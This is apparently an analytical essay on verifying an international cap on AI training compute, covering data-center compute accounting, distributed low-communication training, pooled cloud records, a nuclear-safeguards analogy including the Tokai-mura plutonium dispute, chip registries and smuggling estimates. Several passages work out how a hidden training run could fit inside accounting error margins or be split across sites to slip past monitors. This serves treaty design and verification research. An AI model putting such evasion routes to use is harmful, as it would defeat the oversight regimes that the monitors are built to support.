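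Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The simplest uses chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers show how many hours the chips were active, and the monitor calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken:

*chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)*

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It can range from under 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, so the monitor has to estimate it.

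Another method converts power readings into operations, which requires knowing how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy. That number changes with temperature, clock speed and the kind of arithmetic. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2 percent with the time of day. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform 8N FLOP per token instead of the standard 6N, where N is the number of model parameters. An honest developer who declared the standard figure would leave a quarter of the measured operations unexplained.

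The remaining method compares the power and network patterns of each chip-hour with those expected from the declared workload. This requires classifying workloads, so it is subject to all the errors already described.

The accounts must also cover other kinds of computing, because the same chips can forecast weather or render films. Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle this work. Customers could move it to chips that are not specialized for AI, or show it to inspectors if it is not sensitive. Otherwise, the monitor would have to classify it from its code or data traffic, or develop a separate method for checking it.

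A hypothetical cloud site has 20,000 H100s, which could run for a total of 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. Meters show that they ran for 30 million, plus or minus 2 percent. The customers declare a total of 4.32 × 10^25 FLOP of work. An H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at peak speed, or 1.44 × 10^18 at 40 percent utilization. At that utilization, the declared work would take 30 million chip-hours, exactly the metered figure.

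The monitor does not know that utilization was 40 percent, though. If it can say only that the figure was between 36 and 44 percent, the declared work may have taken as few as 27.3 million chip-hours. The meters may also have read 2 percent too low, in which case the chips were active for 30.6 million. That leaves up to 3.3 million chip-hours for something else. At 40 percent utilization, they would be enough for a training run of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost five times the MIRI draft's ban and close to the estimate for gpt-oss-120B. The table gives the result for smaller errors. (All the margins are illustrative.)

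| Error in metered chip-hours | Possible range of utilization | Most chip-hours left unexplained | Training run that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2% | 36–44% | 3.3 million | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| ±2% | 39–41% | 1.3 million | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| ±1% | 39.6–40.4% | 0.6 million | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

To rule out one banned run at this site, the monitor would need to know both quantities to within about 1 percent. That precision seems unachievable for a public cloud, where customers range from experts to students who leave their chips half idle. Small sites are easier to monitor because the same percentage errors represent less compute. With a tenth as many chips, even the errors in the top row would leave room for only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

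A cautious monitor could assume the highest plausible utilization, so that nobody could gain hidden capacity by being unusually efficient. But if it assumes 44 percent and the customers achieved 40, an honest site would have 2.7 million unexplained chip-hours. A site that had hidden a run of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP could produce the same accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. This is reasonable for a laboratory with one big job but hard to imagine for a cloud with ten thousand customers.

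Repeating the exercise every quarter helps only with random errors, which partly cancel out. Over a year, the site would do four times as much work as in one quarter, but the gap from random errors would only about double. If the monitor's estimate of utilization is wrong in the same direction every time, the gap would also quadruple, to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The provider cannot declare work it is not allowed to see, so customers would have to declare it themselves and keep records good enough for the monitor to rerun parts of it. Small customers would object to the paperwork, and a treaty might well exempt them. But if exempt customers used 5 percent of the active chip-hours in this example, together they would account for 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The monitor would also have to determine whether those customers are really separate, which raises the problem of brokers again.

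### Why training used to need one building

Inspectors can find that the compute accounts balance at every site and still miss that several modest, declared jobs were parts of one large training run. Until recently this was a minor worry, because a large run practically had to take place on one tightly connected cluster.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain how a large training run divides work among its chips. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text, then average their gradients at the end of every step. The chips within a group also divide the model among themselves, each taking some of the layers, or a slice of every layer, and passing its results to the others. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between servers carry tens. The chips work in lockstep, so a single slow or broken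 chip holds up all the others. When Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 16,384 H100s, failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training large models across sites by the usual method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if machines with typical home connections trained a 671-billion-parameter model this way, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

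### Synchronizing less often

Douillard and colleagues introduced a way around the problem in 2023, called DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their parameters have moved. If all M sites started from parameters θ and site 1 ended at θ₁, site 2 at θ₂ and so on, the average movement is

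*Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]*

The software treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Every site then starts again from the updated model. In the original experiments, the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned, with the loss growing as sites are added. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has published a run across close to that many sites.

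Google's researchers have since removed the need for the sites to keep pace with each other. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and continues without waiting for the rest. With eight groups, the method matched the test results of ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, 88 percent of the capacity did useful work, compared with 58 percent under the usual method. The researchers could also combine different generations of chips and borrow spare ones. A company with nothing to hide therefore has good reasons to train this way.

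In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest training run over the open internet. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers from whoever chose to join. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 at any one time. The machines worked separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens and released in 2023. Avraham and colleagues relied more on ordinary hardware, using 330 mostly consumer-grade machines that joined and left over 40 days.

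| Run | Parameters | Who supplied the chips | Training compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 17 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly consumer-grade | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% of the tokens per unit of compute that an H100 cluster manages |

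The first two efficiency figures measure how little time the machines spent waiting for each other, while Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 reflects how much less the model learned from each operation. A cap on training compute is fairly robust to this second loss because it counts the operations performed. A developer who trains inefficiently across many sites uses up the allowance faster and gets a weaker model.

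Whether these runs matter to a monitor depends on the compute cap. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading companies' models. The compute used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading companies, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will catch up this decade, mainly because they could not gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Such networks would therefore not reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP for some time. But Covenant-72B already used almost half the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, and Pluralis-8B used more than twice the amount that would require approval.

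Large companies, which have the chips, are also starting to train across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that by November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were developing networks for clusters too large for one location. Fast cables between data centers are becoming routine, and customers also use them for backups and moving files, so such a cable is a weaker clue than it may once have been that someone is combining two sites for a large training run.

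### Rules that look at one site at a time

Distributed training lets data centers that are each too small to train an important model do so together. An agreement that requires states to register only data centers above a certain size could therefore miss important training runs. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and that monitors might have to watch even fairly small data centers.

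The MIRI draft's threshold is low enough that it would still catch some of these runs. Joining Covenant-72B required a machine with at least eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s, just over the draft's limit of 16 outside monitored facilities. Most of the consumer machines used to train Pluralis-8B would have fallen below that limit. An inspector who examined one of them would also have learned little about the whole, because the developers had split the model into seven stages and each machine held only one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that thresholds for single clusters are not enough, and recommends combining chip registries and memory limits with inspections and whistleblower programs.

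The proposed limits on a site's outside links have a similar weakness. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which cut average traffic by a factor of about 4,400. A limit that stops ordinary training might not stop this kind of training, and a much tighter one could hamper lawful services, especially those that handle video. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that the usefulness of network restrictions is "increasingly questionable".

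Traffic patterns are also ambiguous. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes. A monitor who recorded just the volume of data would see a burst at each exchange, much like one from a scheduled backup.

Some critics think these difficulties make governing AI compute unworkable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* singles out Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling distributed computing everywhere, which is unrealistic at best. This seems too strong. A monitor only needs to control enough of the specialized chips to make a large forbidden run impractical, and a run that loses efficiency by spreading across sites needs more of those chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than buildings because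 few companies can make the chips. But Mueller's argument has some force against very low caps, because consumer hardware can contribute to runs of that size.

### Pooling the providers' records

Another reply is that several providers together could recognize a distributed run that none of them could recognize alone. Suppose four cloud providers each have a customer who used 400 H100s for 60 days. At 40 percent utilization, each customer performed 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which requires approval under the MIRI draft but is below the threshold for its ban. If the four were working on one model, they performed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total, well above that threshold. No provider has reason to suspect its own customer. A monitor with all four sets of records might notice that the rentals began in the same week, that one company paid for them, and that the four groups of chips were exchanging data.

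Kryś and colleagues think that a monitor might detect split runs from how much data a group of chips exchanges and which internet addresses it communicates with, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. Sharing helps only if the providers' records can be matched. Providers would have to identify customers in the same way, down to the company's real owner, and obtain the same details from brokers. They would also have to keep comparable records of chip-hours and network traffic for at least as long as a training run might last. A provider that deletes its traffic logs after 30 days could not help with a six-month run.

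The pool must also be nearly complete. If one of the four clouds stays out, the monitor sees 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the ban's threshold. If two stay out, it sees 1.7 × 10^24, and if three do, it sees only one customer whose use looks ordinary. Companies that own their chips have no rental records, so they would have to report their own use in the same form.

Providers have good reasons to resist sharing customer lists with each other, since the lists are valuable to competitors and privacy and competition law may forbid exchanging them directly. A regulator or an independent clearing house could collect the records instead. Cryptographic techniques can also reveal which customers two companies have in common without disclosing the others. These techniques would work less well for detecting distributed runs, because the customers taking part in a run may not share a name or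 a bank account, and the monitor would also need to compare timing and network traffic.

Pooling will also produce false alarms. Many companies rent from several clouds so that a breakdown at one does not stop their work, and they constantly copy data between clouds. If they all start new projects when the same chip goes on sale, their rentals will begin in the same week. The monitor could narrow the list by asking customers what they were doing and rerunning part of the work, but most of the customers it questioned would be innocent.

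The scheme is most promising against a private company whose government wants to catch it, because that government can compel the providers to cooperate and punish those that falsify their records. Between rival states, the monitor may receive only records that the suspected government has collected, and a government that had ordered the run could also order the providers to alter them. Foreign inspectors could ask for the originals, but no government would readily let a rival read its companies' customer lists. The inspectors could instead compare the pooled totals with the sites' power use and chip counts, which are harder to falsify consistently, but this comparison would again be subject to the errors in compute accounting.

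## Chips that cannot be accounted for

The compute accounts at a data center cover only the chips the monitor knows about. To notice that chips have disappeared, the monitor would need to compare a register of every advanced chip in the country with the chips that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of bookkeeping with plutonium and uranium for decades, and at many plants they do not expect the recorded and measured amounts to match exactly.

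### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a plutonium plant periodically measures all the plutonium on the site and compares the result with the records. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

*MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

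For example, a plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 590 has a MUF of 10 kilograms.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), gave three possible explanations for a gap in nuclear material accounts. Someone may have taken the material, the instruments may have missed material that is still in the plant, or the measurements may have been slightly wrong and nothing is missing.

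A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The operator has to use samples and volumes to estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks, so measurement errors are unavoidable. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts the expected error in such a plant's plutonium balance at 1 percent (one standard deviation). It also defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing.

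A large plant may process 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore need an alarm threshold, a MUF above which they treat the gap as suspicious. If they accept false alarms at 5 percent of honest plants, and the errors follow a bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. A loss of exactly that amount would set off the alarm only half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of setting it off, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

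*smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × relative error × throughput*

The result for this plant is 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports that Marvin Miller of MIT made the same calculation for the Rokkasho plant in Japan in 1990 and got 246 kilograms.

If someone took 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 percent to only about 6 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an alarm would raise a 1 percent suspicion of diversion to 1.2 percent. The absence of an alarm would be just as uninformative, so the balance alone cannot rule out a diversion of that size.

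Inspectors could check the plant's inventory against its records more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between checks. The table assumes that the error stays at 1 percent of throughput.

| Time between balances | Throughput | Standard error | Alarm threshold | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 11 kg | 22 kg |
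| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 5 kg |

A weekly balance would detect the sudden loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium. But Lyman points out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to estimate the amount in the pipes while the plant was running. A thief could also hide the loss within the expected error by taking about 150 grams a week, and have 8 kilograms within a year. The IAEA's glossary calls this "diversion into MUF".

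Inspectors supplement the balance with cameras, seals and checks that the plant matches its declared design. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that judging safeguards only by measurement precision underestimates them, but that the contribution of the other methods is very hard to quantify.

### The plutonium at Tokai-mura

In the 1990s, Japan and the IAEA had a long dispute over a gap of this kind. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai-mura opened in October 1988 to make reactor fuel from powdered plutonium and uranium oxides. Workers handled the powder in 17 glove boxes, sealed chambers that they reached into through built-in gloves. Some of the powder stuck to the machinery and collected in cracks and corners. Engineers call this trapped material holdup.

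In *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF*, Takahashi, Seya and Hirata (1990) explained that the holdup, the nuclear material left in the equipment, was difficult to clean out completely because the equipment was hard to take apart. They worked for the plant's operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC). PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States had built a device that estimated the holdup from outside the glove boxes.

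The designers had expected about 1.5 kilograms of holdup per box, or 26 kilograms in all. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, inspectors found about 20 kilograms in 1990, and the amount had almost quadrupled by May 1994. Three of the boxes held a total of 43 kilograms. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) gives the device's official margin of error as 10 percent, though some engineers thought it was as high as 15. For 70 kilograms of holdup, that is an error of 7 to 10 kilograms. Even if all the missing plutonium had been in the boxes, the IAEA could not have used these measurements to show with 95 percent confidence that nobody had taken 8 kilograms.

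The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the boxes, remove the powder and analyze it chemically. PNC resisted, and the two sides argued in private. On 9 May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a watchdog group in Washington, published a letter to the US Secretary of State calling for the plant to close until PNC had cleaned it out. A spokesman for Japan's foreign ministry replied that the plutonium was "not 'missing' at all" and added, "It is there." Yukiya Amano, a ministry official who later became head of the IAEA, said that Japan had told the agency everything. Nuclear Monitor reported that officials had left the discrepancy out of their records of the plant's plutonium until the institute raised it. But the IAEA already knew about the 70 kilograms, because the institute had learned of them from the agency.

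Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese physicist who campaigned against nuclear power, told The Christian Science Monitor that the unaccounted-for plutonium was "probably not a case of diversion", though he said other countries might think it was. North Korea soon used the case against the IAEA, which was pressing it to account for its own plutonium. In a statement that the agency circulated as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994), a North Korean spokesman accused the agency of "double standards", described the 70 kilograms as undeclared and called the possibility of diversion "undeniably high". North Korea had an obvious motive for this reading, but the measurements could not disprove it.

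PNC then agreed to shut down the plant. It removed and cleaned the old glove boxes and installed new ones that trapped less powder, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms. The recovered powder showed that most of the plutonium had been where Japan said it was. More than two years after the dispute became public, the uncertainty was still about one significant quantity.

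PNC also had drums of scrap from fuel-making. *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (1998) cites press estimates that the scrap contained 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium, and says it could be a greater problem than the glove boxes. Lyman puts the measurement error for heavily contaminated scrap at 10 to 50 percent. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year program to process the scrap into a form that inspectors could measure better. In 2005, Lyman could find no public account of the outcome.

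A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura had a larger gap. In January 2003, Japan said the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than the estimates for its incoming fuel implied. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003) reports that the IAEA remained confident nobody had diverted any plutonium. A few months later, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to discarded fuel tubes, leaving 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman questions how the government could have calculated such precise figures from material that is so hard to measure.

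Sometimes a gap has a physical cause that nobody suspected. In 2005 the accounts at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, gave the first sign that a broken pipe had been leaking for eight months. The leak had spilled about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant.

### The same balance for chips

The same formula works for chips. Suppose a treaty's registry lists 2,000,000 H100-class chips in a country at the start of the year. During the year, importers and factories add 500,000, and owners export 100,000. At the end of the year, inspectors and owners together count 2,385,000.

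*2,000,000 + 500,000 − 100,000 − 2,385,000 = 15,000 chips missing*

The gap is 0.6 percent of the 2,400,000 chips that should be there. Several innocent causes could explain it. (The rates below are illustrative.)

- **Failures.** If 2 percent of the opening stock breaks down during the year, 40,000 chips fail. If technicians forget to report one failure in ten, 4,000 chips will seem to have vanished.
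- **Scrap.** A company may send old servers to a recycler whose receipt gives their weight but not the chips' serial numbers.
- **Resale.** When a bankrupt start-up's servers go to auction, the seller may remove the chips from its records months before the buyer registers them.
- **Late records.** At 500,000 chips a year, the country receives about 1,370 a day. If importers register chips at the port but inspectors count them only after installation, an average delay of 11 days accounts for all 15,000.
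- **Stock older than the registry.** The opening figure has to include chips that people bought before anyone had to register them. If the negotiators overestimated that stock by 0.75 percent, the whole gap is a mistake in the first line of the accounts.

Errors in the opening stock can also hide a diversion. If inspectors' year-end count included 20,000 old chips that owners had never registered, those chips would offset 20,000 that someone had taken. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted chip parts before export controls took effect, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (the silicon pieces at the heart of chips) for Chinese firms. A registry of finished chips would not include dies stored in a warehouse.

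If someone did take the 15,000 chips, they could do a great deal with them. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, the chips would perform

*15,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP*

That is 47 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training runs, and about nine times the estimate for training gpt-oss-120B. The group would need to house the chips, which would draw about 10 megawatts at their rated power, not counting cooling. The monitor could look for that power use, but the group could divide the chips among several sites.

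A treaty would need to define its own significant quantity for chips. About 320 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at the same utilization. That is 0.013 percent of the chips in this example, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium is 0.1 percent of the large plant's annual throughput. To detect one significant quantity, the accounts for chips would therefore have to be about eight times as precise relative to the stock. The monitor also would not know at first how large a gap to expect in an honest country's accounts.

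### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium, because they are discrete objects with serial numbers, while plutonium processed in bulk can stick to the inside of pipes. The IAEA makes the same distinction for nuclear material. It expects a nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) where a plant processes material in bulk. Where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation.

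With a good registry, the monitor would have a list of the 15,000 missing serial numbers. It could ask the last known owner of each chip for the repair record, the recycler's receipt or the buyer's name. The monitor might find that 9,000 were in one delivery still waiting at a port, or that 6,000 came from a single company that had stopped answering letters. Plutonium accounting seldom produces such leads, because one kilogram of powder is hard to distinguish from another.

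Serial numbers also let inspectors check a random sample of chips. Suppose the registry lists 2.4 million chips as present, but 320 are actually at a secret site. Inspectors who tried to find about 22,000 randomly chosen chips would expect to choose about three of the 320, and would have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one. If one entry in a thousand was also wrong for innocent reasons, they would find about 22 other discrepancies, and would have to investigate all 25. Investigating 25 discrepancies is much easier than measuring 8,000 kilograms of plutonium to within 2 kilograms.

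The method depends on matching each number to a real, working chip. The IAEA's glossary describes how states could replace diverted fuel assemblies with dummies or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Similarly, a company could put a new label on an old chip or move the same servers between two buildings. To detect this, inspectors could run a quick test on each chip and visit both buildings on the same day.

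Chips also lose their usefulness much faster than plutonium. Epoch AI assumes that chips typically last three to six years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Older chips are also slower. In Epoch AI's conversion, 400 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, equal 126 H100s, so 15,000 missing A100s would count as about 4,700 H100-equivalents. A ten-year-old gap in the chip accounts would matter little if the missing chips had since worn out, unlike a gap of the same age in the plutonium accounts.

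Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a capability that takes 320 chips and 90 days today would take 107 chips next year and only 12 in three years, which is below the draft's limit of 16 outside monitored facilities. The IAEA has kept its significant quantity at 8 kilograms for decades, but a chip treaty would have to keep lowering its own. A gap that inspectors had accepted as harmless could become serious while the missing chips still worked.

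### Estimating smuggled chips

Real chip counts are much less certain than the registry's count in this example. The best evidence comes from estimates of how many American-designed chips smugglers have taken to China in violation of US export controls. A count of the chips in a country should include smuggled ones, whether or not the state is legally responsible for the smugglers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate is the average of two others, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale inside China.

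To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected a dozen cases from indictments and news reports. They range from a college student with six chips to a scheme involving about 80,000, and add up to roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

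Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the 282,000. The larger is the American prosecution of three people connected to the server maker Super Micro. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the servers reached China.

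In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The other 50,000, mostly of the newer Blackwell generation, have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They may be in China, in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

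The detection rate is an even greater source of uncertainty. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1 million at a rate of 10 percent. Epoch AI uses this range of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60 percent. It bases its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and concedes that it cannot determine the right rate from the evidence.

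The resale estimate starts from the black market in China, where reporters have interviewed dealers and seen contracts and photographs. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and multiplies that number by a typical range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips. Multiplying two very uncertain numbers produces an even wider range, and a few large dealers can account for most of the total. Dealers may also exaggerate their stock, and two dealers may offer the same chips.

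| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion | through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

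These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk based their figure on the one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's resale method also follows CNAS. Some of the same chips probably appear in both of Epoch AI's calculations. Epoch AI also notes that averaging the two narrows the combined range, which makes the result look more precise than either method alone can justify.

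### Comparing two countries' trade records

Customs records provide another way to look for missing chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia.

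Economists call this comparison mirror statistics, because each shipment should appear in both countries' records. CFR's *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* explains that a persistent gap suggests one side is misreporting, and that the countries' incentives often indicate which. A smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because selling the chips in China is legal. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers with AI chips in a shipment declared as ordinary computer parts. If they had missed it, Malaysia's records would not have shown any servers leaving.

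The gap has innocent explanations too. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, but this adds only a few percent and could not explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Goods that pass through a third country are a bigger problem. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a firm in Singapore, which sells it on to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore and China an import from Malaysia, both correctly. CFR notes that trade through Hong Kong has similarly distorted the comparison between Chinese and American records.

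Customs codes are also too broad to identify AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the codes for processors and data-processing machines only as a proxy, because they also cover ordinary equipment. To convert $3.2 billion into chips, an analyst would have to guess how many of the servers were for AI and what each one cost. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips if every server was of the same kind. Adding these to the smuggling estimate could count some chips twice, because chips from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers may be in both figures.

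Searching for individual shipments avoids some of these guesses but finds far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Even when every known shipment is documented, investigators may not learn where the chips end up. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore traced servers from the United States through its own territory to Malaysia, but did not know where they went next.

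### Counting the world's chips

A monitor could also start from the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those it can locate. For most chips, no company publishes the total. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter by an average price per chip. The prices come from news reports and analysts. For an H100 or H200 in 2024, they ranged from $25,000 to $32,000, so the same revenue could represent 28 percent more chips at the low price than at the high one. Epoch AI also has to estimate each chip model's share of the revenue.

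Nvidia's chief executive said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These are good estimates for outsiders working from revenue, but the Blackwell figure is 460,000 chips too low, about 30 times the gap in the hypothetical registry.

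Bookkeeping mistakes can be even larger. Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's chips, by subtracting the holdings of named companies from total sales and assigning the rest to "Other". In April 2026, it found that it had counted the chips owned by Oracle, a cloud company, twice because it had not properly subtracted them. The correction reduced the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, which is more than the median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China.

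Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real performance, so two analysts who agree on the number of chips could disagree about how many H100s they equal. For China as a whole, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on AI computing systems as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

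These are outsiders' estimates, and a treaty monitor could do better with Nvidia's shipping lists and access to data centers. It would still need to know how many chips China held when the treaty began. Estimates of the number smuggled range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that gap of 1.3 million is almost 90 times the 15,000 missing in the example. Many owners would be reluctant to register smuggled chips because their suppliers might then be prosecuted in the United States. An undeclared chip in China could therefore be part of a secret training project or belong to a company that was only protecting its dealer. An amnesty for chips registered in the first year would give such companies a reason to declare them.

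## Explaining a rival's sudden gain in capability

A monitor might confirm that every registered chip in a country is where it should be, and then see a company there release a model far better than its declared compute should allow. A secret training run would explain the gain, but so would several other causes, most of which would not violate a cap on training compute.

### Six explanations

The developer may have found better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations. It may have distilled a stronger model. It may have built on a model whose parameters another company had published, so much of the training took place elsewhere. The new model may also use more compute on each answer, by reasoning longer or making several attempts. Or the test questions may have leaked into its training data, which raises the score without making the model more capable.

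Each cause should leave other signs besides the jump itself.

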